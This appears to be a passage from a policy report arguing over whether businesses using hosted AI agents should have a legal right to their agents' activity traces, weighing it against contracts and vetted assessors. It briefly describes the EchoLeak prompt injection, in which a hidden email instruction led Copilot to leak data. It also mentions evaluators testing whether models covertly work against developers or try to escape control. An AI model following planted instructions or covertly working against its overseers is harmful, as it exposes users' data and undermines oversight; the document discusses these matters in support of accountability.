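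The AI Act also defers to financial regulation. A financial institution that deploys a high-risk system meets its monitoring duty by following its sector's governance rules, and keeps the logs as part of the documentation those rules require. The more detailed rights of access in finance will therefore come from outside the AI Act.

The retailer gets none of this. The payment company in the refund example is a financial firm, but its audit rights cover its own suppliers, not the retailer's agent vendor. A bank that used the same agent to settle card disputes would have a statutory basis for demanding an audit clause if the work was important enough, even though the records and possible mistakes would be much the same as the retailer's.

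### How far the Data Act reaches

The Data Act, Regulation (EU) 2023/2854, has applied across industries since September 2025. Part of it gives people and companies access to data from the connected products they use, such as cars, appliances and industrial machines. Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 Questions About the EU Data Act* lists usage logs recorded by the product, its software or its companion app among the data covered. Users can also have the data sent to a third party of their choice. These rights are very close in form to what supporters of a telemetry right want for agents.

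A refund agent, however, is not a connected product. Gauci (2026), in *The EU Data Act and Generative AI*, explains that the Act covers virtual assistants only insofar as they interact with one. A company whose agent operates connected warehouse machinery could claim the data from that interaction. The retailer's agent only searches documents and calls software, so this part of the Act gives the retailer no right to the agent's data.

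Another part of the Act helps customers leave cloud services. It applies to "data processing services", which broadly means services that give customers on-demand access to shared, scalable computing resources. DLA Piper (2025) expected that most providers of online software would have to comply, and France Digitale's *Data Act What impact on European SaaS startups and scaleups* (2025) quotes Commission guidance that the term is meant to include software as a service. Gauci reports that a later version of that guidance, from January 2026, excludes some of this software. The Commission's example is music streaming, where the customer pays for music rather than configurable computing.

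Agents fall on both sides of this line. Gauci thinks that paid access to a model through a programming interface is probably covered and that an ordinary consumer chat product probably isn't. A legal assistant that only delivers research looks like the streaming service, while a platform where customers configure document retrieval and choose their own models starts to look like cloud computing. The retailer's case would depend on how much of the agent it can configure. If it only uploads a returns policy and switches the agent on, its claim is weak. The model host's service may well be covered, but the right would belong to the vendor, because the vendor is the host's customer.

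If the platform is covered, the retailer could take its "exportable data" to another provider or to its own computers. Mondaq's *The Data Act Part II Key Considerations Regarding Cloud Switching* defines this as the input and output data, including metadata, that the customer's use generates directly or indirectly, excluding trade secrets and material protected by intellectual-property rights. The order number, the refund request and the final answer should qualify. The retailer could argue that a record of which policy the agent retrieved is metadata generated by its use, but the vendor could reply that the record reveals how the search system works.

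It is less clear that the Act covers reasoning traces. Gauci concludes that it provides no route to model outputs as such, citing a recital that excludes information derived by complex proprietary algorithms. But that recital deals with data from connected products, and a customer could argue that the cloud rules have their own definition of exportable data, which expressly includes output data. Until a court decides, the best guide is the contract, which must list every category of exportable data and any exclusions for the provider's trade secrets, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

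A bigger problem for monitoring is that the right is designed for customers who are leaving. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter VI* reproduces the rule that providers must remove obstacles to ending a contract and moving the data elsewhere. The provider can require up to two months' notice, and the contract normally ends when the switch is complete. The rule also protects customers who use several providers at once, which gives some support for exporting data without leaving, but the detailed procedure assumes that the customer is leaving. A retailer that discovers in June that its agent has issued wrong refunds needs the traces that month, while it is still using the agent.

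Data-protection law probably also gives the retailer a right to audit the vendor. Under Article 28 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company that processes personal data for a client must let that client, or an auditor the client appoints, check that it is following the rules on such processing. The vendor probably has this duty because it handles the names and orders of the retailer's customers. The audit would cover where a customer's data went and how well the vendor protected it, but it would be hard to extend the audit to why the agent treated the returns window as 60 days.

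### Rules outside the EU

In US consumer lending, the deployer is the lender. Regulation B, which implements the federal law against discrimination in lending, requires lenders to tell applicants why they were refused credit. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) cites a 2023 circular from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which said that lenders using AI could tick reasons on a sample form only if those reasons accurately reflected the factors behind the refusal. A lender whose agent consults several databases would need the tool results and retrieved context to give accurate reasons, but the regulation gives it no right to obtain them from the vendor that holds them.

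US banking guidance comes closer to the European financial rules. In 2023, regulators jointly advised banks to negotiate audit rights and access to information with third parties. The guidance does not have the force of law, so if a vendor refuses, the bank must decide whether to accept the risk.

As first passed in 2024, before the legislature postponed its start date, Colorado's AI law required developers of high-risk systems to give deployers documentation for their impact assessments, such as model cards. That is a legal right to information from the vendor, but only about the product in general, much like the documentation that Unless offers. It would cover a system's known limitations but not what the system did at a particular time.

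Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI names traceability and auditability as requirements, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, but the framework is voluntary. According to the same paper, older audit rules, including those in US health-privacy law and the payment-card industry's security standard, are based on the assumption that one application carries out one transaction. The refund run doesn't fit that assumption, because its records are spread over four companies.

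## The case for a legal right

A bank that uses a hosted agent for important work can insist on an audit clause, while a retailer that uses the same agent gets whatever record the vendor chooses to sell. The argument for a general right is that the retailer needs the record for much the same reasons. Deployers are responsible for what their agents do, so they need to be able to supervise them. Most are too small to negotiate this with the few large vendors. Many use agents from several vendors and need compatible records. Outsiders can also learn from an agent's failures only if someone other than the vendor has a record of them. Various people have argued for parts of this case, but most don't call for a legal right.

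### Responsibility and supervision

In its guidance *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority says a business is responsible for its AI agent's actions as it would be for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer law risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

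The CMA also expects businesses to monitor their agents, and gives a refund agent as an example. It says someone with suitable experience should regularly review the agent's exchanges with customers and check that it applies the right time limits and amounts. If the agent overlooks an extended returns policy, the business should quickly refine the prompts and workflows.

A review of the agent's exchanges could catch the retailer's wrong refunds, but not the outdated policy that caused them. The retailer might rewrite the agent's instructions, as the CMA suggests, and still see wrong refunds. But the CMA asks only for a review of exchanges and leaves the retailer to raise compliance with its supplier.

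Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* approaches the same problem through the law of agency, which covers people who act on behalf of others. Under the legal definition given in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026), an agent acts subject to the "right of control" of the principal, the person who appointed it. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US law, requires a human agent to make reasonable efforts to tell the principal about facts that the principal would want to know or that matter to the agent's duties. The agent must also keep accounts. The principal is liable for harm caused by its own negligence in choosing, supervising or controlling the agent.

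A supporter of the right could argue that hosted AI agents break this pairing. The deployer still has to supervise, but the software cannot owe the deployer a duty to report, and the vendor that holds the facts may never have agreed to one. Kolt uses agency law only as an analogy for AI agents and draws a weaker conclusion, that developers and regulators should make visibility a priority. Kolt cites proposals for logging and for giving outside auditors more access to the underlying models, but does not propose that customers own or receive the logs.

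Kolt's discussion of liability also suggests a different solution, which is to allocate liability partly by who could have prevented the harm. That depends on who had information about the agent and who could change it. A deployer that could not see the trace would then bear less of the loss, and a vendor that wanted to share the liability would have a reason to open its records. This would help the two companies divide the loss, but it would not help the retailer stop next week's wrong refunds, and the retailer would still have to answer to its customers in the meantime. The argument from responsibility therefore still holds, at least for whatever records supervision requires.

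### Bargaining power

Without a legal right, deployers could still try to buy the traces they need, but few may have the leverage. Chan and colleagues observed in 2024 that the most capable models were available only as hosted services, and that companies providing access to agents would hold substantial power. In the US, Senator Warner's office (2026) argued when it circulated a draft AI AGENT Act in June that individual and business customers need real choices, and that without competition a few major players could dominate the market.

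The draft's access provisions, however, are meant to let people choose which agent acts for them on large online platforms. According to Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, platforms with at least 50 million US customers or subscribers would have to maintain an interface for independent agents. More choice might eventually get the retailer better terms from its vendor, but the interface would not give it the trace from the refund run.

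Even in a competitive market, buyers might not ask for the right records. Kolt notes that users tend to know little about an agent's abilities and limitations before they deploy it, especially in a new setting. The retailer would probably realise only after the wrong refunds that it needed the version history of each retrieved document, and by then it would have signed the contract. A vendor may also not find it worthwhile to build a feed for one small customer, whereas a duty to provide one to all customers would spread the cost.

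There is little evidence for this part of the case. Warner's office and Chan and colleagues describe market power in general, but give no examples of vendors refusing buyers' requests for traces. Some vendors have also added exports without being legally required to, as Anthropic did in October.

Small deployers' poor records may have another explanation. The International Center for Law & Economics, a US research organisation, told the standards agency NIST that smaller deployers underinvest in telemetry because they can't tell how overlapping privacy and communications laws will treat monitoring. If so, some of them may be leaving available exports switched off, and clearer rules on monitoring would help them more than a new right. But clearer rules wouldn't help a company whose vendor offers no records to collect.

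A badly designed rule could weaken buyers' position. Chan and colleagues warn that if useful tools were open only to agents from certified companies, users would face strong pressure to use those companies, whatever their practices. An expensive telemetry duty could create similar pressure by driving out small vendors.

### Tasks that cross vendors

Suppose the refund agent asks a delivery agent from a second vendor to arrange collection of the headphones, and the courier goes to the wrong address. The first vendor's log shows that its agent sent an address. The second vendor's log shows a successful booking. Neither vendor has much reason to show its log to the other. The retailer is the only company with a contract with both, so it is the natural party to put the logs together, if it can get them.

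Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that signs of an incident may be spread across partner companies, cloud providers and the developers of connected applications, none of which sees everything. Chan and colleagues suggest that combining logs from several agents could show how a malfunction spreads between them. *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), a draft for an internet standard, describes an auditing layer that would link events from separate systems into one verifiable trail.

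The linked records also have to show which company was responsible for each step. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) discusses a platform that identifies an agent by its isolated computing environment and the program that called it, but does not tie the agent to a registered legal person. This matters more when the work involves several organisations. In the courier example, the retailer could match two technical identifiers and still not know whether the second vendor or one of its subcontractors had changed the address.

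This argument supports a common format at least as much as a right of access. With access alone, the retailer could have two logs it can't match, since agents in Kovrr's test varied enormously in how much they used the standard names. Vendors could also agree on a format voluntarily. A right of access would help mainly where a vendor doesn't want to share its half of the record in any format.

### Learning from incidents

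Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, to show how little outsiders can currently learn. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and public advisories described what had happened but left out the details that would show how and why the agent followed the instructions. It may have failed to detect that they were malicious, or it may have detected this and followed them anyway.

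These possibilities could call for different fixes. To tell them apart, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the agent's outputs and its reasoning trace. To judge whether Microsoft's fix was adequate, they would also need the documentation and change logs for Copilot's defences.

Public databases of AI incidents rely on news reports and voluntary submissions and lack activity logs, so they do not fill the gap. Developers can investigate their own failures, but Ezell and colleagues think they have little incentive to share some of their findings. Another retailer on the same platform might have the same fault in its search index and never hear about it.

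Customers are often in a good position to notice problems. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. With a hosted agent, the deployer's staff may notice a problem while the vendor holds the evidence.

The evidence may not last long either. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. If the refund platform did the same, most of the record of a fault that ran for three and a half months would be gone unless the retailer had kept its own copy.

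However, the access that Ezell and colleagues recommend is for incident investigators. They want developers and the companies that run agents to store complete logs for an initial period and hand them over on request. A government could require that without giving customers any access to the logs.

A customer's right to telemetry would mainly help customers investigate small failures. The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, major disruption of infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights. No public investigator will open a case about a pair of headphones, so if the retailer can't investigate, probably nobody outside the vendor will. Other companies might still not learn from what the retailer finds, because deployers have their own reasons to keep embarrassing mistakes quiet. Sidhu and colleagues propose monitoring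 guidelines and a common reporting template, and a right to telemetry would probably need something similar before other companies benefited.

### Support for logs and support for a right

Many more people support logging than support the right, so support for the right is easy to overstate. Chan and colleagues discuss three measures. Agent identifiers show other parties that they are dealing with an agent, and can carry details such as who is using it. Real-time monitoring checks an agent's activity as it happens and can flag or block it, without necessarily storing anything. Activity logs keep certain inputs and outputs for later investigation.

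In Chan and colleagues' scheme, the companies that run agents and the providers of tools keep the logs. *Law at the Speed of AI* summarises the proposal as giving visibility to "deployers, users and regulators". Chan and colleagues use "deployer" to mean the vendor, so the mention of deployers does not support the retailer.

Chan and colleagues also do not advocate implementing the measures immediately. They want more research on the measures and their effects on privacy and the concentration of power, and suggest that voluntary standards could come first. They mention that regulators could require certain businesses that use agents to adopt visibility measures. This would give the retailer a duty, and the retailer might then need the vendor's help to comply.

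The conclusions of an international meeting on AI safety, held in Singapore in May 2026, list auditability among ten principles for managing agents. Under this principle, "authorised parties" must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during a run and afterwards. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, worked on the conclusions.

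The conclusions also assign roles. Agent developers should build logging that captures inputs, tool calls, results and reasoning, including rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information. They should also give end users an interface for inspecting what the agent did for them. Deployers should configure the logging, protect the logs and set up alerts. When several agents work together, whoever runs the coordinating layer should keep the records coherent.

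This would cover nearly everything the retailer wants to see. But it is good-practice guidance that creates no legal entitlement, and it doesn't settle who counts as an authorised party. A vendor could build the full log, show the retailer only a simple list of actions and reasonably claim to have followed the principle.

Explicit calls for a right are rare. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) makes the clearest one, arguing that people are entitled to a complete, verifiable and tamper-evident record of every action an agent takes on their own hardware. It reasons from data protection that if people have a right to see the data others hold about them, they should also have a right to see what agents did on their behalf.

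Zhang has in mind individuals who run agents on their own machines, where no vendor controls the log. A retailer with a hosted agent has nearly the opposite problem, because the vendor can control the log. The analogy with data protection is also weaker for companies, since the right to see one's own data belongs to individuals. A company's claim to telemetry therefore has to rest mostly on its responsibilities as a deployer.

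Buyers' groups and officials do not seem to be campaigning for a right to hosted agents' traces. Although this might be because the market is so young, it is some evidence against an urgent need. If many deployers badly needed traces and could not get them, their trade associations would probably be complaining by now.

### The terms a right must settle

A law would first have to specify who holds the right and against whom. The retailer has a contract with the platform vendor but not with the model's host, so the vendor would need a matching right against its own suppliers. Otherwise, the retailer's record would cover only what happens on the vendor's platform. The law would also have to specify whether the deployer can appoint a third-party monitor and what the monitor must do to protect the data.

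The law would also have to specify which parts of a trace the right covers, because a bare right to "logs" would let a vendor hand over a list of timestamps. One way to be more precise is to start from what a deployer needs to prove, as *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) does. To show that the agent in use is the one in the documentation, the deployer needs a run record that identifies the versions of the agent's model, tools and controls. To show that a person approved every message sent outside the company, the deployer needs a permission for each one that covered the action and its inputs and was valid when the action ran, though even that would not show what the person understood.

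*Agentic process evidence* (2026) cites a similar requirement from OWASP, a software-security organisation, to log security-critical actions that an agent initiates, recording who approved each action, when, with what inputs and with what result. For the refund case, the most useful addition is the full provenance of any external data the agent retrieved, which *Beyond Predictable Paths* calls for. The law would have to deal with reasoning traces separately, since vendors often withhold them and they are weaker evidence than tool calls.

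How quickly deployers need the data depends on what they use it for. Data for a dispute over who pays can arrive weeks later, but deployers need it within hours to stop a run of wrong refunds. Kolt doubts that people can keep up with agents' speed and scale, and considers using other AI agents to monitor them. That monitoring would require a continuous feed. A right to data only on request would also need a minimum storage period, or the vendor may delete the data before the request arrives.

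Legislators could name a standard such as OpenTelemetry or require only a documented format that software can read. Naming a standard would make records easier to compare, but might tie the law to a vocabulary that is still changing. Either way, the record needs identifiers that stay the same when one vendor's agent hands over to another's.

If vendors could charge whatever they liked for the data, the right might do little for small deployers, who would still have to bargain for access. Making vendors provide it free would mean that customers who never look at a trace help to pay for it. Capping the price at the cost of supplying the data is an obvious compromise, though someone would have to check the vendor's figures.

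The law would need exceptions for personal data, trade secrets and security, and perhaps for small vendors or low-stakes agents. Chan and colleagues describe ways to limit access without refusing it. The recipient might see a summary of a record, a version with identities removed or the full original. They might get every record, only those that match an approved search, or particular ones after showing a compelling need. An independent adjudicator could decide hard cases. The law would also have to accommodate deployers that have asked their vendor to store nothing.

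Finally, the law needs to provide a remedy when a vendor withholds records. A regulator could fine the vendor, or the deployer could leave the contract without penalty. Damages would be harder to obtain, because the retailer would have to prove what caused its loss, and the missing trace is the best evidence of that. A court could presume, unless the vendor shows otherwise, that the trace would have supported the retailer's account.

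## The case for contracts, or for vetted assessors, instead

A right with all of those terms would require substantial legislation, and there are two serious alternatives. One is to let deployers obtain traces through their contracts with vendors, which compete for their business. The other is to give expert assessors or public authorities access to the full record, but not every customer.

### Leaving access to contracts

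People who favour contracts can accept most of the argument from responsibility. They can agree that a retailer responsible for its agent's refunds needs to know how the agent decided on them, but they deny that the retailer needs a law to find out.

The best evidence for relying on contracts comes from October and November 2026, when Anthropic opened one beta that sends customers their traces and another that lets them run managed agents on their own premises. No law required either. Once one vendor offers a full trace, its rivals have a commercial reason to match it, so the gaps that the AI Agent Index recorded at the end of 2025 might close before a legislature could pass a bill.

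Contracts also suit customers with different needs. The retailer mainly wants to know which version of a policy the agent read. A bank may want a live feed of every payment, and a law firm may want its vendor to store nothing at all. Each could negotiate what the record covers, how long the vendor keeps it and how quickly it arrives. A statute would have to fit all of them or make exceptions.

A mandate could also lock in the wrong format. OpenTelemetry had no standard field for approvals when Kovrr checked in 2026, so a law requiring vendors to export the standard fields would have let them leave out every approval. This is a good argument against writing a particular set of fields into law, but a much weaker one against requiring vendors to hand over records in any documented format, although third-party monitors would then still have to translate between vendors' formats.

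Vendors have had little reason to make these arguments in public, since hardly anyone has proposed the right. The closest public argument is a comment to NIST in which the International Center for Law & Economics attributes small deployers' limited telemetry to legal uncertainty.

The main weakness of the market argument is that buyers can't easily see what they are paying for. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, note that competition already pushes companies that host models to minimise downtime, and point to the service-level agreements in their contracts. That works because customers notice within minutes when a service stops, whereas they won't notice that a trace omits the policy search until somebody needs that record. A careful buyer could test for this in a trial by changing a policy and checking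 whether the trace showed which version the agent read, but a small retailer would have to know to test for it.

Competition also mainly benefits a company's direct customers, so the retailer would get Anthropic's new traces only if its platform vendor passed them on. Financial regulation is also a discouraging precedent, because EU legislators thought it necessary to write banks' audit clauses into law even though banks have far more bargaining power than an online shop.

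### What a mandate would cost

The other objection from this side is cost, which is easy to estimate roughly. Suppose a small vendor has 100 customers like the retailer, each with 2,000 agent runs a day. Each run has ten steps, and each step adds 20 kilobytes of new text, or about 3,300 words. The vendor keeps records for six months and pays 2p per gigabyte per month for plain storage. All these figures, including the price, are assumptions.

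The size of the record depends heavily on how the vendor stores it. At each step, an agent's software sends the model all the text so far. Suppose a run has ten steps and each adds 20 kilobytes of text. If the vendor keeps every input in full, it stores the first step's text ten times, the second step's nine times, and so on, which adds up to 55 portions, or 1.1 megabytes. If it stores each piece of text once and notes which steps used it, the run takes up only 200 kilobytes.

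| What the vendor keeps | Size per run | Stored after six months | Storage bill per month | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step, with all its input | 1.1 MB | 39.6 TB | £792 | Nothing |
| Every step, with each text stored once | 200 KB | 7.2 TB | £144 | Nothing, if the notes are accurate |
| The first 4,000 characters of each text | 40 KB | 1.4 TB | £29 | The rest of any long document |
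| Names, times and identifiers (1 KB per step) | 10 KB | 360 GB | £7 | Amounts, and what the documents said |
| Full records of 1% of runs | 1.1 MB | 396 GB | £8 | 99 runs in 100 |

Even the largest bill is about £8 per customer per month, but real records can be larger. Codex's four-step task in Kovrr's test averaged 675 kilobytes per step. At that rate, the vendor would pay about £4,900 a month, or £49 per customer.

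Searching the records costs more than storing them. If a search service charged 50p for each gigabyte it received, the full records would cost the 100 customers a total of £3,300 a month, compared with £600 if each text were stored once. The complaint that agent telemetry is expensive is probably strongest when applied to search. CNCF presents the OpenTelemetry Collector, which receives the data, as a place to filter and reduce it.

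With filtering, someone has to choose the rule before knowing what will go wrong. The retailer might keep full records only of runs that move money. If one run in ten does, the £144 bill falls to about £14, and the record of the wrong refund for the headphones is kept. But if the agent wrongly refused customers their money, those runs would contain no payment, and the filter would delete the full records of all of them. If the retailer instead deleted the text after 30 days, everything from March and April would be gone by 14 June. Storing each text once saves more than four fifths of the space without losing anything, so it seems a much better place to start.

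Small vendors have more reason to worry about building the feed. The feed must separate one customer's records from another's and keep working each time the agent changes. If two engineers on £100,000 a year took six months to build it, the work would cost £100,000, more than ten times the vendor's annual storage bill for the full records. Spread over 100 customers, that is £1,000 per customer. A vendor with 10,000 customers could do the same work for £10 per customer. A mandate might therefore help large vendors at the expense of small ones and reduce the competition that the market argument relies on.

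This is a real cost, though perhaps smaller than the estimate implies. A vendor already needs much of this record to debug its own agent, and one that builds on Claude can now get a standard trace from Anthropic and label each run with the customer's name. Legislators could also exempt small vendors or give them longer to comply. But an exemption would leave those vendors' customers without a right to telemetry, as they are now, and many of those customers may well be small themselves.

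### Expert assessors in place of customers

Supporters of vetted assessors accept more of the case for a right than supporters of contracts do. They agree that a vendor's own summary is not enough and that someone outside the vendor should learn from its failures, but they deny that this person has to be the customer.

Full traces can contain trade secrets and other people's data, and most retailers employ nobody who can interpret a reasoning trace. A few experts bound by confidentiality could see far more than any vendor would willingly send to thousands of customers, and could compare failures across those customers.

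Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) makes a version of this argument about the company's own models. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives outsiders deep access and has them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. It wants these evaluators to have expertise in testing frontier models and no equity in the company.

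Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, is one of the evaluators that want this kind of access. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught incidents such as that year's breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place it uses a model. A customer's trace would not show these procedures or the earlier problems in development.

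### The assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced in October 2026 that staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, had begun working inside the company. According to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators station in the largest banks.

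OpenAI followed on 16 November, naming four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out their own terms. Mowshowitz's newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes much of the rest.

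| Assessor | What it studies | What it may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The company's risks, incidents and practices | Much the same as Anthropic's own risk staff | Its own assessments, with redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Saved versions of the model, records of training and test runs, monitoring records | Its own findings; OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
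| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Public and unreleased models, some training data, test results, monitoring systems | Two reports, with redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, unedited reasoning traces, transcripts of past runs | One report, on released models only |
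| Goodfire at OpenAI | How models change during training | The models' inner workings | Findings as the work goes on, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The two companies' terms differ considerably. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September to give outsiders employee-level access. Transluce says its access is not comparable. It has six weeks on site, and OpenAI must approve its staff and decides each request to see more. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of the promise. Mowshowitz agrees. He welcomes the choice of assessors, though he thinks Goodfire's part looks like contract work.

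Some of the conditions protect the assessors. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI declined, and will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo says OpenAI can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can use what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo verifies it independently, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

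Anthropic gave up its veto over what METR publishes. It can still require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. According to Сизов, these include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

METR's first results under closer access show how much redaction can still matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&amp;D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that rival developers could use the confidential details to move faster. METR also writes that Anthropic could redact any non-public information in the post, which sounds broader than the categories in the October announcement.

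An earlier review had weaker terms but no redactions. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the company's internal report to work from, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it. Anthropic probably made no cuts because these METR reviewers had seen much less that it wanted to keep secret. Better access for assessors does not automatically give readers more evidence, so readers have to place more trust in the assessor's judgment.

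Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to that. She thinks outside evaluators have a valuable role, but argues that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgments, particularly when researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. The refund case is much easier to judge, because anyone who can read the two policies can tell whether the agent used the right one. There is therefore less need to reserve the record for experts.

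### The distance from a developer's models to one refund

A bigger problem for this position is that the assessors aren't studying agents like the retailer's. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says its first assessments focus on "models during training and internal use". Even if the retailer's agent ran on an OpenAI model, the stale policy would be on the platform vendor's computers, where none of these assessors works.

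For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR studied whether AI agents in daily use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against the companies' intentions. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. This is strong evidence that vendors can show outsiders very sensitive records when they want to. But the report covers only agents that AI developers use themselves, so it gives a deployer no information about its own runs.

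If METR came across the retailer's run, Anthropic could require it to redact the details as customer data. That rule protects the retailer's customers from publicity, but METR's terms give the retailer no way to ask what METR saw.

Legislators could design a scheme that suits deployers better, in which accredited assessors inspect a vendor's records when a customer complains. If an assessor charged £800 to examine one run, no retailer would pay that over a £129 refund. But if the old policy had caused one such refund a day since 1 March, the retailer would have lost about £13,500 by 14 June, and the fee would be small by comparison. The retailer would first have to notice the pattern, though, which is hard to do from the agent's answers alone.

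Assessors also couldn't find such faults by reading every run. The hypothetical vendor has 200,000 runs a day, and at one minute each, reading them would take more than 400 people working eight-hour days. Assessors would have to take samples or use software. The retailer is better placed to choose which runs to open, because it knows its own policy and which customers have complained. If it had the traces, it could also get outside help, such as Docent, a tool Transluce makes for analysing what agents did.

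OpenAI's principles for outside assessors also include time for the company to fix a problem before anyone publishes it, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This delay is sensible for a security flaw, but if the fault is in a vendor's search index, other retailers could keep paying wrong refunds in the meantime unless the vendor warns them privately.

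### Auditors and government monitoring

Outside audits are becoming more common in the US. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, AI companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic signed it and is working with METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its four assessors as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord.

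The pledge brings auditors into companies that supply many of the models behind agents, and it could expose weak controls that customers would never see. But it covers only the companies that signed it, and no statute backs it. The retailer's platform vendor doesn't have to hire an auditor, and an auditor who approved the model host's controls would have no reason to look at the platform's copy of a returns policy.

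Governments could instead collect the information themselves. Stein and colleagues argue that governments should lead the monitoring of AI after release, because companies have little incentive to share what they know and outside researchers have limited access. They suggest starting with figures such as how much each industry uses a model, what people use applications for and how often the applications use tools. Their example is Britain's statistics office, which already receives combined data from payment companies. They prefer to link these figures to incident reports, so that officials can trace harm back to a cause.

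They also acknowledge the difficulties. Voluntary requests depend on goodwill, and the companies that answer may not be typical. Industry-funded monitoring can be of low quality. Officials also need to know enough to ask for the right data, which is hard with a technology this new.

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot of this kind of access, in which three outside research groups designed their own studies of real usage. Anthropic collected the data and gave the groups only combined results, which they analysed themselves. Combined figures protect users' privacy and can be used to answer questions about whole industries. They might show that refund agents' use of tools had doubled, but not which policy one agent read on 14 June.

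Stein and colleagues also suggest that governments could explore an ombudsman to whom citizens report harm from AI, which comes closer to addressing individual cases. If legislators opened it to businesses and let it demand traces from vendors, the retailer might get an answer without holding the record. That would suit a dispute over who should pay for three and a half months of refunds, but it would be too slow to stop the next wrong refund. An ombudsman could also examine only the records that the vendor had kept, so the scheme would still need a law on what vendors must log and for how long.

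## Whether a vendor can be trusted to report on its own agent

An ombudsman, an assessor and a customer would all have to start from records that the vendor made. The vendor needs good records for its own debugging, but it also has commercial interests that conflict with honest reporting. It can charge extra for the records customers would need to notice its mistakes, and it can leave out or delay bad news. It can also choose the tests customers use to judge its product, or buy the companies that make those tests.

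None of these problems requires anyone to lie. Fixing one may also do nothing for the others. For example, a vendor that provides logs for free could still keep quiet about a gap in them.

### Charging for the log that revealed a break-in

The best-documented case of a vendor charging for telemetry involves email rather than agents. In May and June 2023, hackers whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558 got into mailboxes at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce Departments. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated major cyberattacks, linked the group to China in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

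Microsoft's email service admits anyone who presents a valid token, a digital pass that Microsoft signs with a secret key. The hackers had one of those keys and used it to forge tokens. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in 2021 but had not done so. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks let it work for business and government accounts too. Customers could not have fixed these faults.

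The State Department detected the intrusion first. Its security team had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that searched a log of access to staff mailboxes for odd patterns. On 16 June 2023 the rule produced several alerts. The activity could have been normal, and the rule had raised false alarms before, but the team investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day. Over the next ten days, Microsoft confirmed the intrusion and found that it had affected 21 other organisations.

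The department could write that rule only because it paid for a premium licence; Microsoft did not give the mailbox log to customers on its standard licences. According to HealthITSecurity's *CISA Warns Critical Infrastructure of APT Actors Targeting Outlook Online*, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, knew of no other log that would have revealed the activity. CISA later imitated the hackers' method and concluded that they could not have avoided leaving entries in the log.

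The Commerce Department did not have the licence. Microsoft switched on fuller logging for the department after the attack, but could not supply the earlier records because it had never collected them. Microsoft first told the department that the hackers had taken data on 21 June, and logs it provided later showed that they had got in by 6 June. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre could not verify Microsoft's account of earlier activity because the British victims did not have the log either.

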